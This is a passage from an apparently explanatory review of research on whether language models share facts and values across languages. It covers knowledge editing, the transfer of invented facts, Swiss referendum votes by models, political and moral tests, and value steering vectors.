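However, an edit that fails to spread doesn't prove that the model stores two copies of the fact. The editing method ROME treats a layer as a memory in which a pattern for the subject retrieves a pattern for the answer, and it rewrites one such link. If Turing's Russian name produces a slightly different pattern from his English name, an edit made with the English name may not affect the Russian one, even though both names led to the same stored fact before. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found this kind of failure, in which an edit barely changes the other language's representation. It also found a second kind, in which the edit changes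 that representation in a different direction from the one needed for an edit in that language. Making the representations more similar helped edits spread but didn't consistently make them succeed. So 8.4% is probably too low an estimate of how much the languages share.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided editing altogether. They trained their own models and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. For English and Arabic, they then fitted

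accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (times seen in English) + β₂ × (times seen in Arabic)

The ratio β₂/β₁ measures the effect of an Arabic mention of a fact relative to an English one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so a thousand Arabic mentions had about the same effect as nine English ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was still only 5.9%.

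To find the cause, the team trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, so the word "bicycle" shared no tokens across the copies. The facts did not transfer at all. When the team forced matching tokens to share half of their vectors, the ratio rose to 83%. Separate vocabularies are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring, even when grammar and culture are identical. They aren't the only obstacle between real languages, because replacing each Arabic word with an English one raised the ratio to only 12.6%.

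This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Wu, Conneau and colleagues that small two-language models hardly need a shared vocabulary, because they tested the transfer of skills rather than facts. A skill can carry over if the two languages have similar internal layouts, and Gaber and colleagues found that the two copies of English did. To carry over a fact about Cultramive, the model has to connect the company's names in the two languages. This is especially hard for invented companies because no other text links their names across languages, whereas ordinary web text often links "Canada" and "加拿大". Real models probably share well-known facts much more than the 0.9% figure suggests, and rare facts much less than the models' shared word meanings suggest. Blends of hidden states kept the right answer fairly well for capital cities, but those are well-known facts.

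### More capacity, more separation

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) found signs that separate storage increases with model size in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which suggests that it isn't only a weakness of small models. The paper used multiple-choice questions on reading, general knowledge and common sense, so its results concern reasoning as well as recall.

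The logit lens, applied at regular intervals through the network, gave the probabilities of the answer choices in the question's language and in English translation. In the middle layers, the smaller models favoured English. In the largest models, probability shifted towards the question's language, starting at layer 22 in Gemma 2 27B. The more probability a model gave to the question's language relative to English, the less it tended to benefit in that language from what it could answer in others. On the general knowledge questions, this correlation was −0.9 in the smallest Gemma model and −0.4 in the largest.

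Lim and colleagues conclude that large models process languages more in separate spaces but have enough capacity to do well in them. Neither the logit lens nor their plots of the models' states can establish this alone. The states group by language in the larger Gemma, but separate groups can still have the same internal layout. The features of Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggested the opposite trend, with larger models sharing more between languages.

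In a more informative experiment, they steered the models towards English, using the average difference between the hidden states for questions in English and for the same questions in another language. In the smallest Gemma, this made the answers more accurate and more consistent with the English answers, while steering the other way made them worse. Steering worked best in the middle layers, well before the final layers that Wang and colleagues bypassed. Larger models gained less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B, stronger steering could make the answers more consistent with the English ones but less accurate.

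### When both answers are acceptable

Some factual questions have more than one right answer, which places them between facts and values. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives the example of the nationality of someone with two citizenships. He repeatedly asked four models such questions in six languages and measured how much the distribution of answers differed between languages, on a scale where zero means identical. The average difference was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations.

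Telling Gemma 3 12B to answer from the perspective of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian person often moved its English answers towards those it gave in that person's language. The other answer was evidently available in English, so neither a missing fact nor a loss in translation explains this kind of difference. The prompt language had affected which answer the model selected, and Manev calls the inconsistency "at least partly a selection problem". Training the model on culturally specific everyday scenarios also shifted its factual answers in the same direction, though many of the shifts were not statistically significant.

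The distinction between consistent answers and shared representations also applies to values. A model could condemn the parents' ultimatum in both English and Chinese because it has one judgement of such cases, or because it learned two that agree on this story but will differ on the next. As with facts, the Chinese version might fail to activate something that the English version activates, or the last layers might change the verdict.

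Questions about values have no equivalent of a factual question's correct answer. If a model's middle layers favour "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada but the model answers "Toronto", researchers know that something went wrong on the way to the output. Suppose instead that the middle layers lean towards "the parents are wrong" and the model then defends the parents in Chinese. The last layers might have distorted a judgement, or they might have completed one that was still unsettled. The earlier lean might also reflect only the words closest to the hidden states of a model trained mostly on English. Researchers would need some other standard, such as the verdict the model gives in Chinese across many wordings of the question.

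For the same reason, it becomes unclear whether a repair has helped. Wang and colleagues could tell that their shortcut helped because accuracy rose along with consistency, and the losses in Qwen 2.5 32B were visible because some answers became wrong. If the same steering made a model's Chinese verdicts match its English ones, researchers could measure only the match. Lim and colleagues warn against using such English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks because doing so could reinforce cultural bias.

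## How much do expressed values change with the prompt language?

The paternity test story shows that a verdict can flip with the prompt language, but measuring how often this happens requires many questions with reliable translations and clear answers. Swiss referendums come close to meeting these requirements, because the government explains every proposal in an official booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and voters can only answer yes or no.

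### Forty-eight Swiss votes

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave these booklets to nine companies' flagship models and told them to vote without explaining themselves. The 48 votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and the main comparison used only the short summary of each proposal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, which left eight models:

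| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
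| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of the 48 proposals, and Mistral on half of them. Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between pairs of languages. All of Llama's significant differences involved Italian, in which it rejected only about three proposals. Barmettler classes 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative, so Llama must have approved at least 20 of the first group and 14 of the second. This looks more like a tendency to approve proposals in Italian than a political outlook.

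Grok has the opposite tendency in every language. Nearly all its answers are no, which inflates its consistency score. Even if its four answers on each vote were independent, they would all match on about 61% of the votes. For Qwen, which has the same consistency score, the figure would be about 12%.

The size of Mistral's jump from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh is uncertain because the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The 82% comes from about 28 answers, 23 of them yes. If Mistral had voted no on the 20 proposals it refused, its yes share would be 48%, and if it had voted yes on all of them, 90%. Even 48% is far above 17%, so there is a shift. The refusals also inflate Mistral's 50% consistency score, because the score ignores them and only the other three answers had to match when Mistral refused in Romansh.

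If a model had absorbed the values of each language community, its German and French answers should differ most on the proposals that divided German- and French-speaking cantons. Barmettler found no such link, but a test with 48 proposals would miss a modest link almost half the time.

GPT-5.4's consistency may also have little to do with values. Its German answers matched the actual result in 97.9% of the votes, and its training data may have included many of these results. A model that has memorized a result could give the matching answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but Command A and Llama each had only eight such votes.

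### A political test in 14 languages

The Political Compass Test uses people's level of agreement with 62 statements to place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight open Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each test condition, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other details. They used the probabilities a model assigned to all four possible answers instead of a single chosen answer.

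Changing the language often moved a model by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Debevc and colleagues also had the models play political roles, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, and these roles usually kept their order on the map when the language changed. They conclude that the models probably apply one broadly shared representation of ideology, and that translations and language-specific token probabilities then shift the result slightly. This explanation is close to the late-output hypothesis.

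The evidence for this reading is indirect, since the team did not examine the models' hidden states. The roles are also far apart. On the economic axis, Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of free markets, so a shift of less than one point could hardly change their order. To keep that order, the model mainly needs to understand the role in each language. It could do so and still express different views in each language without an assigned role.

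Small shifts in the total score can also hide large changes on single issues. Going from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the score by 1.11 points on average. A model could reverse its answers to several statements between Slovenian and French and still get nearly the same score if the reversals cancelled out. Equally, a shift of 0.8 points could come from a few badly translated statements.

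The order of the answer options can matter much more than the language. With "strongly disagree" listed first, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. If a model favoured the first option more strongly in Persian than in French, its scores would show a political difference between the two languages. To correct for this, Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and their labels and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the same position scores zero. A score near zero therefore does not prove that a model is moderate. The smallest Gemma model scored close to zero, but its answers to individual statements leaned left or right no more consistently than random answers would.

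### Dilemmas about cars and bribes

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested narrower preferences, using moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The team wrote 460 scenarios, presented each with the groups in both orders, and translated them into 107 languages. They tested 19 models, now several generations old, and measured six preferences in each, such as how often it spared people over animals or the young over the old.

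The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, apparently in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, always spared people over animals in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference for athletes over larger people. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) also found differences between languages in five models. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) found that such differences don't necessarily match cultural differences between people.

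These differences may partly come from Google Translate, which Jin and colleagues used for all the scenarios. They checked some translations by hand and had online workers rate the quality in 44 languages. But the English scenarios contain only 61 different words, so one poor translation would affect many scenarios. If the Hungarian for "large man" sounded more flattering than the English, that alone could weaken the apparent preference for athletes, and adding more scenarios with the same word would not correct the error.

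In one test in *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each of six languages. They asked 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters to reason step by step in the prompt language, and compared the models' choices with the human ones. They measured agreement with the weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

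This gap is large, but a low score can mean either that a model misunderstood the dilemma or that it judged the dilemma differently. A model that always said yes would score 0.33 on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so the Hindi result looks more like difficulty with the task than a distinct set of values. On Chinese dilemmas with Chinese judgements, the models scored highest in Russian, which is also hard to explain by culture.

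The reasons the models gave varied less than their choices. Another model classified the explanations of Qwen 3.5 27B, the most accurate of the 13. It labelled the explanations in five of the languages as relying mainly on consequences, and the Hindi ones, which were also shorter, as relying mainly on duty. Farid and colleagues conclude that the language changes moral judgements more than it changes moral reasoning. But a written explanation may not match the computation that produced the choice. The team also did not vary the reasoning language separately from the prompt language, as Li and colleagues did.

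### Repeated answers to the same dilemma

A model may also answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. Barmettler set the temperature to zero, which makes the model give its most likely answer. This makes the result repeatable but can exaggerate small differences. If the probability of a yes is 51% in German and 49% in French, the model appears to hold opposite views in the two languages.

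In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) instead asked each question 10 or 20 times with random sampling turned on. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated how acceptable actions were from 1 to 5 in nine languages. In one story, a police officer falsely accuses a driver of running a red light, and the driver pays a bribe to avoid a costly court case. Powdthavee hypothesized that languages carry traces of their speakers' experience with corrupt or reliable institutions, so a model might excuse the bribe more readily in Bengali than in Danish.

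The first study found no support for this idea. The prompt language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Powdthavee also calculated the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings for each story. It averaged 0.19 for stories about institutions and 0.20 for stories about private matters such as deceiving a friend.

The second study added versions that left it unclear whether the institutions worked. The standard deviation for these averaged 0.18 (range 0.04 to 0.34), compared with 0.15 for the versions that named the failure openly. This difference, the main one Powdthavee had planned to test, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The unclear versions did differ more between languages than the private dilemmas (p = 0.007), but this may partly reflect the number of translations. Each unclear story had one translation per language, while each private dilemma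 had two, and averaging over two can reduce the effect of chance differences in wording.

Powdthavee also expected the ratings to differ more between languages when their speakers' institutions differed more. The correlation was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but he decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the results.

Language may affect individual models more than these small numbers suggest. Each language's average pools all six models, so if one became stricter in Hindi and another more lenient, the two changes would cancel out. In the Swiss votes, the large shifts were specific to individual models, with Llama standing out in Italian and Mistral in Romansh. The 0.2% is also a share of all the variation, most of which presumably comes from differences between the stories and between the models.

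### How much would a paraphrase change?

Translating a prompt also rewords it, so a comparison between languages needs a baseline from paraphrases within one language. Jin and colleagues measured this baseline for two Llama 3 models, using five versions of each prompt in 14 languages. The models gave the same answer to two versions in the same language 81% of the time, and to at least four of the five versions in 76% of cases.

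Both figures fit a simple model in which about 62% of answers stay the same however the question is worded and the other 38% are coin tosses. Two coin tosses match half the time, so pairs would agree in 62% + 19% = 81% of cases. Four coin tosses all match one time in eight, so four paraphrases in one language would all agree in only about 67% of cases. Llama 4's 58% across four languages is not far below that. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it shows that a low consistency score alone is weak evidence of different values. Llama's 94% yes votes in Italian are better evidence of a real language effect, since random changes would not all go in one direction, though that effect seems to be a general tendency to agree.

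For the paternity test story, a convincing experiment would use several English versions and several Chinese translations by different people, each checked by translating it back. The model would judge every version many times, with "the parents are wrong" listed first in half of the runs, and the researchers would report refusals separately. If the model backed the parents in most Chinese versions and condemned them in most English ones, and its judgments differed more between the languages than between versions in the same language, the wording of a single translation could not explain the difference. If the difference also appeared in other stories about duties to parents, it would look even more like a difference in values.

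The two most consistent models in the Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are closed, so outside researchers can't read or change their hidden states. Explanations based on open models, which are usually much smaller, may not apply to GPT-5.4, whose votes almost never changed with the prompt language.

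## Are values represented the same way across languages?

If a model's answers oppose the parents' ultimatum in English but support it in Chinese, the model may have learned two versions of a value such as respect for parents, or one version that influences its answers more in Chinese. Both would produce the same answers, so researchers examine how the value is represented in the hidden states of open models.

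### Turning a value into a direction

The usual tool is a value vector, which is a steering vector built from pairs of texts. In each pair, one text fits the value and the other conflicts with it. For honesty, one might describe a man returning a lost wallet and the other the same man keeping it. The researchers run all the texts through the model and calculate, at each layer:

v = average hidden state (texts that fit) − average hidden state (texts that conflict)

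Both texts in a pair are in the same language and describe nearly the same situation. If a hidden state is a sum of parts for language, situation and value, subtracting one text's state from the other's cancels the language and situation parts and leaves the value part. The resulting vector from Chinese text can therefore match one from English text even if the model's Chinese and English states are far apart.

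To test a Chinese vector in English, researchers can check whether it tells English texts apart. It succeeds on a pair if the text that fits the value lies further along the vector:

v(Chinese) · h(English text that fits) > v(Chinese) · h(English text that conflicts)

Guessing would be right half the time. Researchers can also add the vector to the hidden states while the model answers English questions, and check whether the answers move towards the value. Only this second test, called steering, shows that the vector can affect the answers.

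### Seven values in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for seven concepts (commonsense morality, duty, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness) into 15 other languages. They tested three model families: Llama-2-chat, trained mostly on English; Qwen-chat, trained mostly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more balanced mixture.

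Even the smallest model recognised the concepts at least 65% of the time in every language in its training text, including the hardest, Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of that text. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ exceeded 81% in ten of its twelve languages. These figures come from the best layer in each case. Accuracy and the similarity of the vectors across languages both peaked in the middle layers, as expected if the values are part of the shared concept space.

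The similarity was uneven, however. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, the vectors for other languages resembled each other more than they resembled the English ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Llama-2 handles other languages through English, since their vectors should then resemble the English ones most. The machine translations may share some quirks that the English originals lack, but BLOOMZ was given the same translations and its English vectors did not differ from the rest in this way.

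In BLOOMZ, the outliers were the four languages with the least training text. Tamil and Telugu, which are closely related, had little in common with the other languages but closely matched each other. The same was true of Swahili and Chichewa, which are also closely related. In the small Llama-2-chat, the similarity of two languages' vectors had almost no correlation with how closely the languages are related (−0.04) across all pairs, but the average correlation was 0.77 when only pairs with similar amounts of training text were compared. The model had apparently learned which languages are related, but the imbalance in its training data hid this in the overall correlation.

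The team also tested how well one language's vector detects a value in another language, compared with that language's own vector. In Llama-2-chat and Qwen-chat, vectors from languages with a lot of training text often did better than the smaller language's own vector, and the reverse was rare. Results for BLOOMZ were more balanced, except for the languages with the least training text.

The English vectors may do better because they are less noisy, as they may have been in Schut and colleagues' steering experiment, rather than because the smaller languages borrow their values from English. If the languages share one direction for fairness and the model's poor Swahili makes the Swahili estimate of it noisy, the English vector will do better in both languages. Xu and colleagues report a check suggesting that differences in accuracy don't fully determine the pattern, so noise may not be the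 full explanation.

Xu and colleagues also found evidence that models represent the refusal of harmful requests similarly across languages.

A more basic limit is that both the texts and their labels came from English. A vector that detects fairness in Swahili therefore detects what was labelled fair in an English dataset, and it might miss a different idea of fairness that the model had learned from Swahili writing. The team deliberately left such cultural differences for later work.

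### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured models' support for the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, which the paper calls Chinese Social Values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

For each value, the team took 200 topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas in Chinese, each with one option that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it for something else, such as personal gain. Two reviewers independently judged all 19,200 dilemmas, and the team kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team then translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and a student of each language proofread the translations.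 The full dataset of 86,400 dilemmas therefore contains 14,400 situations, each in six languages.

Four models read the test dilemmas and rated, from 0 to 4, how much the option that upholds the value resembled the choice they would make. The averages below seem to be rescaled so that 100 is the maximum:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
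| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral-7B scored 63.55 in Chinese and 88.06 in English, a difference of about one point on the original scale. Chinese was its lowest score, but should have been its highest if Chinese prompts brought out Chinese values. The two Qwen models, which are strongest in Chinese, varied least between languages, and Llama was weakest in Arabic. These differences look more like the result of uneven language skill than of culture.

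A low score for one value can reflect a preference for another. In one scenario, Mistral plays the governor of a mountainous county where new resorts would bring in money but could damage wildlife habitats. Approving the resorts counts as upholding freedom, because it stresses the local government's freedom to choose its own path. Mistral rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. In Chinese, its explanation gave priority to protecting nature. The study's definition of harmony includes harmony between people and nature, so the Chinese answer rejects one of the twelve values, freedom, in favor of another, harmony.

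The rating prompt also contains only the option that upholds the value. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads, as Llama 4 did when it voted yes to nearly everything in Italian, will therefore score high. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two options, it chose the one that upholds the value with a probability of about 62% in all four languages, although its ratings were around 90. The scale also varies slightly between languages, because the Japanese prompt uses the phrase for "somewhat similar" in its descriptions of both 2 and 3.

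The team then built a vector for each value, scaled it to length one, and added it to the hidden state in the half of the layers where the two kinds of option were furthest apart. They added it only when the state already pointed slightly in that direction. This raised the average rating for every model in all four languages in the table. Mistral's average rose from 63.6 to 83.4 in Chinese and from 88.1 to 91.6 in English.

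Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas also raised the ratings in five other languages, so the team concludes that representations of these values are partly shared across languages. They translated the test dilemmas into French and Vietnamese for this experiment.

### Why a shared direction can leave different answers

A vector that works in every language seems hard to reconcile with a model that answers differently in each. But steering tests how far an answer moves, whereas a score without steering depends on where it starts. In a simple model:

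log-odds of support = starting point in this language + push from the vector

(The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of support divided by the probability of opposition.)

If we treat Mistral's ratings as probabilities for illustration, 64% support in Chinese corresponds to log-odds of about 0.6, and 88% in English to about 2. A shared vector that adds 1 to the log-odds in both languages would raise support to about 83% in Chinese and 95% in English. The answers still differ, and the gain is much larger in Chinese because the English score has less room to rise.

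Mistral gained only 3.5 points in English, about half of what this calculation predicts, although the steering strength was the same in every language. Either steering had a weaker underlying effect in English, or the ratings don't behave like probabilities.

The starting points could differ because the Chinese version of a dilemma activates the value less strongly, or activates a competing one more strongly, as with the resorts and the wildlife. The model might also be less likely to agree with anything in Chinese. The vector could transfer perfectly in any of these cases.

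In the paternity test story, adding a vector for respect for parents might make the model's answers more favorable to the parents in both languages. Without the vector, its answers might still favor the parents only in Chinese. The model would then use the same representation of the value in both languages but give it more weight in Chinese.

### Values a model shows and values it is told to hold

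Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built their vectors from text that a model wrote, unlike the vectors so far, which came from text that a model read. They used more than 26,000 questions that people had asked chatbots and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, which include benevolence, power, tradition and security.

The model answered each question once without special instructions and once after a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The intrinsic vector is the average hidden state of the answers without instructions that expressed the value, minus the average of those that did not. The prompted vector is the same difference for the answers given after the prompt.

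The team extracted the vectors in English and added them while Qwen2.5-7B filled in a questionnaire by Schwartz, in English and in translation. It describes people with various priorities, and the respondent rates on a six-point scale how similar they are. The table gives the average rise in the score for the value being steered. The last two rows use only the part of each vector that is at right angles to the other vector:

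| Vector from English text | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Intrinsic, without overlap | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, without overlap | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

Both vectors worked in all five languages, and slightly better in Spanish and French than in English. The effect was much smaller when the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. On that test, the intrinsic vectors raised scores by about one point in each language, a tenth of the scale, compared with about a third of the scale on the questionnaire. Some of the questionnaire effect may therefore come from how the model uses rating scales.

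The prompted vectors also contain something besides the value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the average difference made models follow instructions more readily, even instructions unrelated to values, such as one about grammatical gender in a translation. In Korean, the prompted vector worked just as well without its overlap with the intrinsic vector, so its success there could come from making the model follow instructions more readily rather than from a shared value.

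The intrinsic vectors are therefore better evidence for shared values, and their overlap with the prompted ones seems meaningful. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The directions shared by the two kinds of vector form a similar pattern, most clearly for Schwartz's four broad groups of values. A single direction for agreeing with everything could not produce that pattern. But the team tested the pattern on vectors from English answers, and the gains in the other languages are averages over the ten values, so they don't show whether, for example, the vector for power also changes benevolence in Korean.

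### Separating culture from language

A model could have a shared direction for honesty and still learn the habits and beliefs of particular cultures. These are hard to separate from language because, for example, most writing about Persian life is in Persian. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture from language by finding neurons for each and subtracting one set from the other.

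They found language-specific neurons with LAPE on Wikipedia text, following Tang and colleagues. They then applied the same entropy measure to a collection of 85.2 million tokens of culturally distinctive text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, survey statements about values, social norms, poetry, slang and dialects. For each culture, they selected the neurons that were active mainly on its texts and removed those already on the list for its language:

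pure culture neurons = culture neurons − language neurons

On average across four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. The neurons for language and for culture were mostly in the upper layers.

To test what the neurons do, the two researchers set them to zero and measured the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting a text. Removing all the culture neurons for one culture raised perplexity on texts from that culture the most. Removing only the pure ones had about 76.3% of that effect. Perplexity on other cultures' texts hardly changed, and removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

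Some of these neurons may still respond to language rather than culture. A neuron counts as a language neuron only if it is among the 1% most selective on Wikipedia, so one that just misses the cut-off can end up on the list of pure culture neurons. Wikipedia also contains little slang, dialect or poetry, so a neuron for informal Persian would be active in the culture collection but rarely on Wikipedia, and subtracting the language neurons would not remove it. A stronger test would use texts about Persian culture in English and texts about German culture in Persian.

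Namazifard and Galke also found no pure culture neurons shared by all six cultures, and take this to mean that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method makes this result almost inevitable, because it selects neurons that are much more active for some cultures than for others.

Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, not what value judgements it makes. A model without its Persian culture neurons might be worse at completing a Persian proverb and still give the same advice about parents and children. The experiment is good evidence that a model has components for culturally distinctive text that its language neurons don't cover, but whether those components affect its value judgements is untested.

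### Moral values, or good and bad in general

Every value vector depends on the assumption that its two sets of texts differ mainly in that value, but the texts can also differ in how good the behavior is overall. Returning a wallet, for example, is both more honest than keeping it and better in general. Similarly, many of the options that sacrifice a Chinese value involve nepotism, laziness or bribery, and a model could reject all of these without representing what is distinctive about justice or dedication.

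Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this possibility in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using English prompts. A component that changes the answer to a moral prompt might respond to morality, to any judgement by a norm, or just to a cue word such as "morally". To distinguish these, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, and five people who did not know the intended categories checked them. The 227 pairs they kept include:

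| What the pair is about | Better version begins | Worse version begins | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |

Other pairs concern taste, the quality of evidence, or things that aren't actions, such as a harvest. The researchers placed each phrase once before "is morally" and once before "is", then compared the probabilities of next words like "good" and "wrong".

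They had already used activation patching on a separate set of moral prompts to find the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. For each new pair, they now copied every head's output from the better version into the worse one and measured how far the answer moved. They divided each head's effect by the sum over all heads, so that pairs with large effects would not dominate, and then calculated:

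ratio = share of the ten heads on moral pairs ÷ their share on pairs about other norms

The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, whereas it would be well above 1 if the heads served morality in particular. The same heads carry judgements about mocking a child and about forgetting to check a tent. Without the word "morally", they carried the same share even for pairs like winning or losing a raffle, where nobody does anything right or wrong.

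Removing the output of these heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs with the cue word and by 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues took three of its seven concepts from ETHICS, so the vectors for those concepts may largely reflect this general sense of good and bad.

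Liga and colleagues built a vector in the usual way, but only from pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Adding it also made all 14 models judge moral phrases more favourably, as well as phrases about things like harvests. Vectors built from moral pairs pointed in much the same direction as those built from the other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. A Chinese vector for integrity could therefore raise scores in Spanish mostly because the two languages share a direction for "good".

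The cue word mattered most for sparse autoencoder features. The features that had seemed moral were nearly as active on a sentence about a harvest ending in "is morally" as on a moral sentence with the same ending, and they were much less active without the word "morally". They also responded to "ethically", about four-fifths as strongly. If they respond to a synonym, they might well respond to a translation too. In that case, a feature that is active for both the English and Chinese versions of a dilemma might show only that both versions contain a word for "moral".

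Models can still distinguish between values. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models chose the right one of the five standards 81 to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models they tested, removing the direction for moral words from the hidden state weakened the moral judgement by 2 to 11% and affected other judgements less or not at all. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used violations of social norms as a control and likewise reported separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering along these directions changed the models' moral answers.

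A value vector probably combines a large general part for good and bad with a smaller part for the particular value. Tests in other languages have not separated the two. One could build the general part from pairs about tents and harvests, subtract it from the Chinese vector for integrity, and check whether the remainder still raises integrity more than patriotism or friendliness in Spanish. Liga and colleagues worked only in English, so the general part could also differ between languages.

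## At what stage do value differences arise?

A model can represent respect for parents the same way in every language and still start out more favourable to the parents in Chinese than in English. This difference could arise at any of four stages.

The model may interpret the events differently in each language as it reads the prompt. The paternity test story doesn't give the parents' motives, so a model might assume in Chinese that they want to protect their son and in English that they want to control him. In the middle layers, the model may weigh the same facts differently, for instance by giving the son's duty to his parents more weight in Chinese. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning may also differ between languages. Or, as the late-output hypothesis claims, all these steps may be the same in both languages, and the verdicts may differ only because of how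 the model words its answer.

Each stage predicts different experimental results:

| Where the difference arises | Which language the verdict follows | Choice of "A" or "B" without written reasoning | What would carry the Chinese verdict into the English run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | the prompt's | differs | early hidden states at the words of the story |
| Weighing considerations | the prompt's | differs | middle-layer hidden states |
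| Writing out reasoning | the reasoning's | the same | the text of the reasoning |
| Wording the answer | the answer's | the same | hidden states from the last few layers |

Reading and weighing are the hardest stages to tell apart, because both can make the verdict change with the prompt language. One way to separate them is to add the missing facts to the story. Adding that the parents want to protect their son, for example, should shrink a difference that comes from reading but not one that comes from weighing. Powdthavee made a similar comparison with the bribery stories and suggests that openly describing an institution's failure can suppress differences between languages, although the drop was small enough to be chance. On weighing, Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which moral considerations could be decoded from hidden states, most easily in the middle layers, though the verdict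 might not depend on them there.

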